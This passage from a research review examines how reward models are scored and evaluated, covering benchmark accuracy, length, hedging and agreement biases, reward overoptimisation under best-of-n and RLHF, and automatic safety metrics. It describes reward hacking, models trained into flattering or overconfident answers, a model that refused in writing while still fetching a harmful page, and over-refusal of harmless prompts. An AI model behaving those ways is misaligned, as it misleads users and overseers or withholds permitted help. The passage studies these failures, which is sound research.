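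An average reward of 4.2 means nothing on its own. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran five reward models on the same set of correct answers from a benchmark. Three models from the Skywork family, which share a training procedure, gave average scores of 4.20, 8.99 and 18.06. A model from the Allen Institute for AI averaged 0.41, and a DeBERTa model averaged 0.51. On that benchmark, the Allen model picks the right answer out of four about 80% of the time. The DeBERTa model has the higher average of the two but picks the right answer only 26% of the time, when guessing would get 25%.

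That DeBERTa model appears to be the one AdaSearch used to score harmlessness, since it has the same name, and Pant probably used it too. A result so close to chance is worrying, but the benchmark is difficult by design, and the model may still distinguish a threat from a polite refusal.

In practice, the missing zero point causes fewer problems than it could in theory. A reward model computes every score with the same weights, so similar prompts tend to get similar constants, and a fixed cut-off can work if someone checks it against human labels. Pant didn't check his cut-offs this way. If every possible answer to an unpleasant question scores below his limit of −3, the procedure counts even a perfect refusal as harmful.

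Some papers also seem to transform the scores before averaging them, which may be partly why AdaSearch's averages are so much higher than Pant's. The averages close to 0.5 that Fein and colleagues report for DeBERTa look like averages of scores put through a sigmoid, and AdaSearch's may be the same. Applying a sigmoid before averaging would distort comparisons even on the same prompts. It turns raw scores of 0 and 1 into 0.50 and 0.73, and raw scores of 4 and 5 into 0.982 and 0.993. The predicted preference is 73% for both pairs, but the first pair contributes about 20 times as much to the difference in averages. The arbitrary constant for each prompt therefore no longer cancels out, and it affects how much that prompt counts.

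If AdaSearch's scores are raw, its lead of 0.05 over the untreated model would correspond to a preference of about 51% for a typical pair of answers, yet GPT-4.1 preferred AdaSearch's answers 87% of the time. Large gaps in opposite directions could also average out to 0.05. Papers could avoid most of these problems by reporting the share of prompts on which the reward model scores one system's answer above the other's. That share doesn't depend on the constants or the scale.

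### Testing a reward model

Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of cases in which it gives the better response a higher score. The benchmark RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including facts, maths and safety. About 70% of them are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

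One area, called Ties, checks the gaps between scores as well as their order. For a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the published table with an average of 84.1 across the six areas. It scores 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

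Agreement with people on matters of taste is much lower. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested the same reward model on users' choices between chatbot answers to subjective questions. The model matched the users' choices 68.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two annotators reread 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. The qualities that seemed to explain one user's choice often explained another user's rejection, since some people like long, detailed answers and others want short ones. A reward model given only the prompt and the response can't match both groups' choices, so some of its errors are unavoidable without information about the user.

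Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to isolate this problem. They had Gemini-3-Flash write one answer that met a particular user's wishes and another that ignored them. Most of the reward models had no information about the user, yet the best result in any subject area was surprisingly high, at 75.94%. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal wishes partly overlap with general quality. Consistent with this, human annotators rated the answers that ignored the user's wishes as somewhat less helpful (4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, against 4.89 to 4.97).

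### Does accuracy predict results?

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly if it predicts how well the reward model works in use. Malik and colleagues tested this for best-of-n with 113 reward models. One language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of maths, knowledge, coding and other skills, and each reward model picked one answer per prompt. The average scores of the picked answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. This is good evidence for using the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-n. The evidence is weaker for safety because none of the seven tests measures harmfulness.

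The benchmark was less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. The worst reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave about the same improvement.

Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because their developers had built them from a different language model than the one being trained. Performance also fell when a reward model's training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading that reward model. The mismatch between DeBERTa and DeepSeek-7B is probably less of a problem for AdaSearch, which selects text without training the language model.

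Noam Razin and colleagues (2025) found, in Malik and colleagues' summary, that a reward model's usefulness in RLHF depends on its accuracy and also on how widely its scores vary across a language model's answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers. One reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. Both have the same accuracy, and best-of-4 picks the same answer with either. But if training works perfectly, it reweights the answers by exp(r/β). With β at 1, this raises the best answer's probability from 25% to 64% with the widely spaced scores, but to only 25.4% with the narrow ones.

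Software can check the answers in every best-of-n test except AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge. The best evidence of what people think of the trained models comes from Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. They used nine reward models to select among answers to 8,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each one's selections with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

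Four of the nine reward models, when used to train Llama, produced chatbots that people liked no better than the original Llama. The original had an Arena score of 1178, those four chatbots scored from 1172 to 1176, and the best chatbot scored 1216. Larger reward models weren't consistently better. Llama scored 1204 when trained with the 7-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model and 1173 when trained with the 20-billion-parameter version.

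Accuracy on individual human choices best predicted the Arena scores among the measures that Frick and colleagues compared. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because training exploits a reward model's weaknesses. With only nine data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest correlation from several ways of combining the categories.

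A reward model's accuracy in ranking whole chatbots had almost no correlation with how well Llama performed after training on its choices. On difficult prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.95), but it agreed with people on only 57% of individual pairs and was one of the four reward models that failed to improve Llama. Athene-RM-8B ranked the chatbots slightly less accurately (0.91) but agreed with people on 65% of the pairs, and the copy of Llama trained on its choices scored 1209. Training needs item-level agreement, which a reward model can lack even when its system-level agreement is excellent.

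In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before naming the better response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. When each supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues found that RRM-32B often picked the right response for a bad reason. For example, it preferred a sympathetic message because the message used bullet points. On one benchmark, the reasons were unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across all the reward models they used for training, accuracy correlated with later performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of cases in which both the choice and the reasons were right correlated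 with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Who or what judged the outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Answer checks, one LLM judge | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Standard benchmarks | Weak beyond the worst models |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | Up to 0.80 |
| Lai and colleagues | A handful, all generative | Reinforcement learning | Answer checks and LLM judges | 0.22–0.38 |

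Much of the disagreement probably comes from the range of reward models in each study. Malik and colleagues included very weak and very strong ones, while those in R-Align had accuracies between 73% and 76% on one of the benchmarks. Correlations shrink when the reward models being compared are nearly alike. If accuracy and results correlate at 0.87 across a wide range, and the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation falls to about 0.33 among reward models whose accuracies vary a fifth as much. R-Align's low correlations are therefore compatible with the high one from best-of-n. They show that a difference of one or two points on a benchmark is a poor reason to choose one reward model over another.

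How the reward model is used also matters. Best-of-n chooses from a few ordinary answers, much like those in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model that writes the answers, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything in its tests, and its scores become less valid. The collapse with RRM-32B happened during such training. The effect that Malik and colleagues found may also have contributed, because Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the model it trained.

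The very high correlations found for sound reasons also call for caution. Gemini-3-Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and then judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. The best reward model in R-Align raised average performance from 53.9 to 61.7, but the entire gain came from three conversation benchmarks graded by LLM judges. Scores on maths, science, coding and precise instructions all fell slightly. The correlations may therefore partly reflect agreement between one language model's judgments of reasons and another's judgments of conversation. Of these studies, only the one by Frick and colleagues asked people whether the trained model had improved.

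### Length, hedging and style

A reward model can be accurate on average and still respond to features unrelated to quality. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2, for such biases. To test for length bias, they took correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184, and had a language model rewrite the correct ones at about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often at either length.

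They also tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answers to questions in four subject collections. The last column of the table shows how far accuracy fell when only the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Correct solution preferred, short | Correct solution preferred, long | Fall in accuracy from hedging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |
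| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
| Allen Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (leader) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, though it seemed able to when the correct ones were longer. Developers had selected the four newer models' training data to stop the models from rewarding length, but they overcorrected, so the models sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

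Favouring longer answers can also look like good judgement on real preference data. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer answer. It agreed with people on 59.8% of difficult prompts, slightly more often than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

DeBERTa's bias may help explain why empty answers scored so badly in Pant's study. The bias probably matters less for AdaSearch, whose answers can't exceed 128 tokens.

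Hedging lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The leader on maths questions scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It also gave wrong answers lower scores when they were hedged, even though a reader would want them to express doubt. A language model trained on these scores would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

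Agreement with the user also affects the score. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the wrong answer highest between 24% and 63% of the time, with the top model on RewardBench 2 at 31%.

The bias towards particular writing styles is new and harder to measure. Fein and colleagues computed how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one of ten language models than under the others. A high value means that the response resembles that model's own writing. These values correlated with the reward scores at about 0.1 on average, and at 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for some language models. The effect is small, but the resemblance value is close to a relative perplexity, so reward and perplexity can improve together simply because a text has moved towards the style of a familiar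 model. Improvements in both may therefore not be independent pieces of evidence.

### What happens when one bias is removed

Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these biases without retraining. For hedging, they average the reward model's internal states for hedged answers, subtract the average for direct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents hedging. Before the model computes a score from its internal state h, they remove the part that lies along p:

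h_new = h − (p · h) p

The penalty for hedging almost disappeared in the newer models, and in DeBERTa it became a small advantage. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed. The same technique removed DeBERTa's length bias, but the model's accuracy on the long solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which showed how little skill it had without the bias. The technique failed for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce harmful agreement without reducing justified agreement or causing other damage. Fein and colleagues don't expect such a simple correction to work for style.

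Removing one bias can strengthen another, as Lamparth and colleagues showed in a reinforcement learning experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens in a response. Responses got shorter, as intended, but the model also worded its answers more confidently and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice results stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

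This is probably because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Once longer answers no longer raise it, other features that do, such as a confident tone, have more influence. But the penalty was harsh. Even the milder of the two settings deducted 4 points for an extra 100 tokens. To make up for that, the longer answer had to be one that about 98% of raters would prefer. A gentler correction might have caused less damage.

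Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or makes the answers worse, even if the testers know the true quality of every response in the set. The optimised model writes new responses, and the fixed set can't show how the corrected scores behave on them.

The remedy is to optimise against the corrected reward model, by best-of-n or by training, and then measure the correctness of the outputs along with several other features, such as length, confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Their argument covers corrections of a single feature, and they include in that group the technique from *One Bias After Another*,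 which several of them co-wrote.

### The standards for evaluation metrics

People who study automatic evaluation met many of these problems years ago. Before reward models were common, researchers trained text generators directly on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words that a text shares with a human-written reference, and got unnatural text with high scores. Gehrmann finds that researchers on reward models and researchers on evaluation metrics rarely cite each other. In his sample, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. He regards reward models as metrics under another name, which implies that developers should test reward models on the existing benchmarks for metrics, and metrics on those for reward models.

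In his experiment on difficult translations from English into German, CometKiwi matched human preferences 68% of the time and GPT-4o 61%, although CometKiwi has only 550 million parameters. From German into English, GPT-4o did better, 71% to 59%. In his test of summaries, the metric trained for the task correlated at 0.59 with human judgements, and the best of the general language models at 0.50. The trained metric had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection of judgements. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a general scorer will be best for a specific property.

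Gehrmann wants developers of reward models to define the property they are measuring, report agreement on individual texts, and check whether the size of a score gap means anything. He criticises benchmarks like RewardBench 2 for ignoring the last two, and describes their accuracy as closer to a system-level measure. That description seems wrong, since RewardBench 2 compares answers to the same prompt. Its Ties section also checks score gaps, but his criticism about gaps is fair for the other five sections, where a reward model gets full marks for putting the right answer first by any margin.

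He doesn't want the two fields to merge completely. A reward model and a metric can share methods and tests, but he argues that Goodhart's law prevents one from replacing the other.

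## When the reward model is both the target and the measure

Goodhart's law applies to AdaSearch because the method chooses answers by their reward scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a search for high scores favours both kinds. Overrated responses are therefore overrepresented among those chosen, even if the reward model is accurate on average for ordinary text. If the same reward model then grades the chosen responses, it repeats its errors, which appear in the results as improvement.

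Reward overoptimisation occurs when raising the reward model's score stops improving real quality or makes it worse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it by comparing that score with held-out evaluations or human judgement. Overoptimisation can't be detected from the score alone, because the score keeps rising.

### How much of a gain is error

Suppose a reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error. Across responses, quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Given two ordinary responses, this reward model scores the better one higher 75% of the time, which makes it about as accurate as the reward models Lai and colleagues used for training.

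Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 30 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.04, so the response picked by best-of-30 has an average score of 1.41 × 2.04, or about 2.89. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score. The true gain is about 1.44, and the rest of the reported improvement is error.

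The reward model is still useful here. A perfect one would have raised true quality by 2.04, and this one achieves about 70% of that gain. But the gain measured by its scores is twice the true gain, which distorts comparisons with other methods. If another method raised true quality by 2 without using this reward model or affecting the errors, it would score 2.00 and rank below best-of-30 in the results table, even though it improved quality more.

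A second reward model can grade the chosen responses instead. If its errors were independent of the first model's, they would average out to zero and the measured gain would be the true gain of 1.44. If its errors also have variance 1 but correlate with the first model's at 0.5, its expected error on a response that the first model scores at s is s × 0.5/2, or s/4. For the best-of-30 responses, that is about 0.72, so the measured gain is about 2.17, a third of which is still error. For a correlation of ρ, error makes up ρ/(1 + ρ) of the measured gain.

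Reward models are likely to make correlated errors because they have much in common. Two models trained on the same preference pairs learn the same labellers' mistakes and tastes, and two built from the same language model represent text in similar ways. Malik and colleagues list 21 top scorers on RewardBench 2, and 16 of them have names showing that they were built from Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Seven of the 21 come from Skywork, and other developers have trained their reward models on Skywork's preference data.

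### From inflation to decline

Real errors are neither normally distributed nor independent of quality. The example also can't explain why quality would fall, because in it a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make this point about the same model of quality plus noise in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They attribute the decline mainly to optimisation producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

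With a small change to the example, true quality eventually falls as more responses are sampled. Suppose that one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10, although its true quality is −5. A best-of-30 sample includes such a response only 3% of the time, so the reported gain is about 3.1 and the true gain about 1.25. A best-of-1,000 sample includes one 63% of the time, which raises the reported gain to 8.0 but lowers true quality to about 2.3 below that of a response produced without selection. A benchmark of ordinary responses would barely reveal the flaw.

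In safety research, an apology could be enough to exploit a reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. Searching for high scores under such a model would favour refusals whether or not the question was harmful.

Errors in the reward model do not always cause true quality to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that true quality can also rise throughout optimisation, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to what the optimiser favours.

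### The classic experiments

Human raters saw the decline in an experiment by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The team, at OpenAI, used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. To control how far each model moved from its starting point, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the probability of that summary under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The average of the logarithm over outputs from the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of distance from the original model. A smaller β lets the model move further from the original.

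Stiennon and colleagues trained models with different values of β against an early version of their reward model, and asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with ones people had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to the labellers. With further optimisation, the labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their choices.

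Light optimisation clearly worked, though. In the main experiment, labellers preferred the summaries of a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only on examples, to the human-written ones 43% of the time.

In the same study, other automatic scores agreed less with labellers when the summaries came from reward-trained models. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the example-trained models, but only about 50% between summaries from the reward-trained ones, no better than guessing. Agreement also fell to 50% or below for the log-probability of a summary under the example-trained models, a measure closely related to perplexity. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

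Measuring overoptimisation precisely would have taken more human labels than Gao and colleagues could afford, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

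With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to each setting, and this β is unrelated to the one in the penalty. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it with runs up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but overoptimised about as much.

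The main weakness is that the "true" reward was itself a model, built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies. If the gold model and a proxy shared a flaw, exploiting it would have counted as real improvement. The experiment also leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their curves are good evidence for how one reward model diverges from another, but a developer can't use them to predict where human opinion will peak. Stiennon and colleagues' result is less precise but is based on human judgments.

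### Newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts.

The highest gold score a proxy reached grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns clearly diminish. These are also best-case results, since the researchers used the gold score to find the best n, which a developer without a gold score couldn't do.

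Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to choosing among normally distributed values using noisy comparisons. The best-of-30 example is therefore more realistic than it looks, at least as a description of the gains before any decline. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Other studies find the same decline with different training signals. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the score used in training rose to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth.

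*Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids treating a model's judgments as the truth by using legal questions with known answers. Of 320 held-out questions, 141 went from right to wrong after reinforcement learning, and only 4 went from wrong to right. The model's answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The task is narrow, but a flawed judge can't explain the result.

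### A recent case of same-model grading

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2025) presents a method called SEA. It starts from a draft response, encoded as a grid of continuous numbers representing how strongly the model favours each possible token at each position. SEA repeatedly adjusts these numbers to raise both the reward and the response's probability under the original model, adding some random noise, and then converts them back into text.

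The first metric in every main results table is the average reward from the same reward model that steered the adjustments. Yuan and colleagues say they used the same model "to ensure the consistency and coherence of the evaluation".

Scoring responses with the reward model being optimised is a sensible check that the optimiser works. SEA is supposed to find responses with high reward, so if the reward hadn't risen, there would be a bug or a flaw in the method. It is also a fair way to compare how well optimisers raise the reward. For example, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) claim in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* that their method reaches higher rewards than best-of-n from the same number of samples. But neither result can show that the responses got better, because the reward would also rise if the optimiser had found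 responses that the reward model overrates.

Yuan and colleagues also report outcomes measured without the steering model. A separate classifier measures the share of harmful responses to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and answers to the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH can be checked against known correct answers. The AdvBench results below are for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The maths results are for its instruction-tuned version, on 200 problems from each maths benchmark.

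| Method | AdvBench reward | Harmful | GSM8K reward | Correct | MATH reward | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | −12.42 | 66.0% | −1.44 | 32.0% | 6.19 | 27.5% |
| Best-of-8 | −9.59 | 49.2% | −1.22 | 42.5% | 4.84 | 19.5% |
| Best-of-32 | −8.07 | 43.7% | 0.47 | 46.0% | 6.49 | 15.5% |
| Best-of-64 | −7.16 | 43.9% | 1.78 | 57.0% | 7.41 | 16.0% |
| SEA | −5.61 | 5.6% | 7.28 | 58.0% | 10.83 | 32.0% |

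SEA's large reduction in harmful responses suggests that it improved safety, but the reward scores are a poor measure of how much. Going from best-of-32 to best-of-64 raised the AdvBench reward by 0.91 without making responses less harmful, and the same happened with two larger base models. On GSM8K, going from best-of-8 to best-of-64 raised the reward by 3 and accuracy by 14.5 points, while SEA raised the reward by 5.5 over best-of-64 and accuracy by one point.

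On MATH, best-of-64 has a higher reward than the untreated model but gets far fewer answers right. This may not be overoptimisation, because the untreated answers probably came from different sampling settings, since best-of-8 has a lower reward than the untreated model, which shouldn't happen if both draw from the same distribution. Among the best-of-n rows, the reward rises by 2.57 while accuracy falls by 7 problems in 200, a drop that could be chance. So a higher reward brought no visible benefit on MATH, though it may not have done any harm.

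The most telling comparison is between best-of-64 and a version of SEA without reward guidance. Their average rewards on AdvBench were about the same (−7.26 for SEA), but 43.9% of best-of-64's responses were harmful, compared with 19.6% of SEA's.

### Remedies

Reporting reward against distance from the original model would at least show how strongly a method has optimized the reward. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.4 for best-of-30. In blockwise search, the divergences of the blocks add up. If answers fill all four blocks, the total is about 8.7 for AdaSearch's schedule of 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates, and about 9.7 for the uniform version. AdaSearch has the same token budget as best-of-30 but ends up about as far from the original model as best-of-16,000 would, so it has far more opportunity to exploit the reward model.

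However, KL distances from different methods can't always be compared directly. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal distances don't mean equal exploitation. The units can also differ. Yuan and colleagues report a KL of 3.91 for SEA and 3.86 for best-of-128, and conclude that SEA exploits the reward model no more severely. The best-of-n figure is for whole responses, but SEA's looks like an average per token, since in one of the paper's examples the KL is around 5 or higher at each position. If so, SEA moved much further from the original model than best-of-128 did. The win rates in the same table are better evidence for SEA. Three outside LLM judges gave it 90% to 93%, against 71% to 76% for best-of-128.

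Limiting KL keeps outputs closer to the text on which the reward model is reliable, but it doesn't improve the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Accuracy can also fall while the KL stays small. In *Better Call Reward*, it fell from 50% to 33% on 84 held-out questions between training steps 15 and 45, while the approximate KL never exceeded 0.008.

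Scoring responses with a held-out reward model takes little compute, so any paper that steers with one reward model could also report the score from another. To compare the two gains, researchers should first rescale each reward model's scores by their spread on the unsteered model's responses. If the gain is then much larger on the steering model than on the held-out one, much of it probably comes from errors in the steering model. Similar gains are harder to interpret, because the two models may share errors. SEA's reward model was trained on Skywork's preference data, so a Skywork model would be a poor check on it. A reward model is also no longer held out once researchers use it to choose settings or decide when to stop.

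Ensembles average several reward models so that their individual errors partly cancel. In the best-of-30 example, steering with the average of four models whose errors correlate at 0.5 raises the true gain from 1.44 to 1.60 and lowers the share of error from 50% to 38%. Adding more models can't bring that share below a third, because averaging doesn't cancel the error the models have in common. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) suggests using ensembles to estimate uncertainty, since disagreement among the models can flag unfamiliar text. This method fails when the models are all wrong in the same way. Aouad and colleagues cite a study whose title includes the finding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

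In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to correct the reward model without new labels. As the language model changes, they retrain the reward model on the old preference pairs, giving more weight to responses that the current language model is likely to write. They report better final models. But heavy optimisation is likely to produce kinds of text that are missing from the old pairs, and reweighting can't supply information about those kinds of text.

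Developers can collect fresh human labels on the optimised outputs, use them to retrain the reward model, and then continue optimising. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, raises the final gold score by βd log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, and the ordinary inflation from noise remains. The benefit may also be short-lived. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the expert was another language model. Updating a proxy that predicted only scores brought it back into line with the expert, but overoptimisation returned within 200 training steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback held up better.

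Labels used for evaluation have to be separate from those used in retraining, or the target and the measure become the same again. The usual objection to collecting separate labels is cost. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) cites the unaffordable cost of human analysis as its reason for using a gold model instead. That is a good reason when tracing a whole curve, with many measurements at each distance. But a paper that claims its method improves on best-of-30 only needs people to compare two sets of finished outputs. The labels would also have to come from people who can recognise a bad answer, since a model can learn to mislead human raters too.

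## Whether automatic scores can measure safety

Calling a language model "safer" can mean that it produces harmful content less often, that the harmful content it produces is less severe, or that it declines more of the harmful requests it receives. The model should also keep answering harmless requests, because over-refusal frustrates users without protecting anyone.

The frequency and severity of harmful output can change independently. A model that stops explaining how to build weapons but starts insulting people may produce harmful content as often as before, but that content is far less severe. A written refusal also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use a given page for a harmful task. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also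 refused in writing in the same turn. A scorer that read only the refusal would miss the fetch.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, distinguish five outcomes: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. A model they trained on labels of this kind refused 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts, averaged over five training runs, but it also refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Both figures come from software that looks for typical refusal wording, and Lyu and Rahmani warn that such figures don't establish whether the content of an answer is safe.

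### What an average reward hides

Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for declining a harmful request, −1 for fulfilling it, 3 for answering a harmless request well and 1 for refusing it. Three imaginary chatbots then get these averages:

| Chatbot | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Average reward, harmful requests only | Average reward, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
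| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 3 | 2 |
| Careful | 0% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| Reckless | 50% | 0% | 1 | 2 |

If a test contains only harmful requests, a chatbot that refuses everything scores the same as one that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. AdaSearch's harmlessness results come from a dataset of harmful questions, so they don't distinguish between the two. Adding harmless requests gives the second chatbot a higher score, but the one that refuses everything can then score the same as a chatbot that fulfils half of all harmful requests.

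A good average can also hide rare but severely harmful answers. If one system's 1,000 answers all score 2, and another has 995 answers at 2.1 and five at −10, the second has the higher average, 2.04. A reward model may not even score the worst answers that low, since its scores don't measure how much damage an answer could do.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train models with a reward that scores final answers to harmful prompts by how little harm a moderation classifier finds in them. A model could get nearly full marks by refusing everything, so they add harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, mark each output as safe or unsafe and separately count how often their method changes an answer that was already safe. Their average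 safety score is therefore the share of outputs marked safe. This is easy to interpret, but it treats a rude remark and instructions for making a poison alike if both count as unsafe.

Perplexity does not measure safety, because harmful text, such as clear instructions for poisoning someone, can be as predictable as harmless text. *Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues, 2023) defines its goal as much lower toxicity at about the same perplexity, but unchanged perplexity is not evidence that toxicity has fallen.

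### Rare harm in small samples

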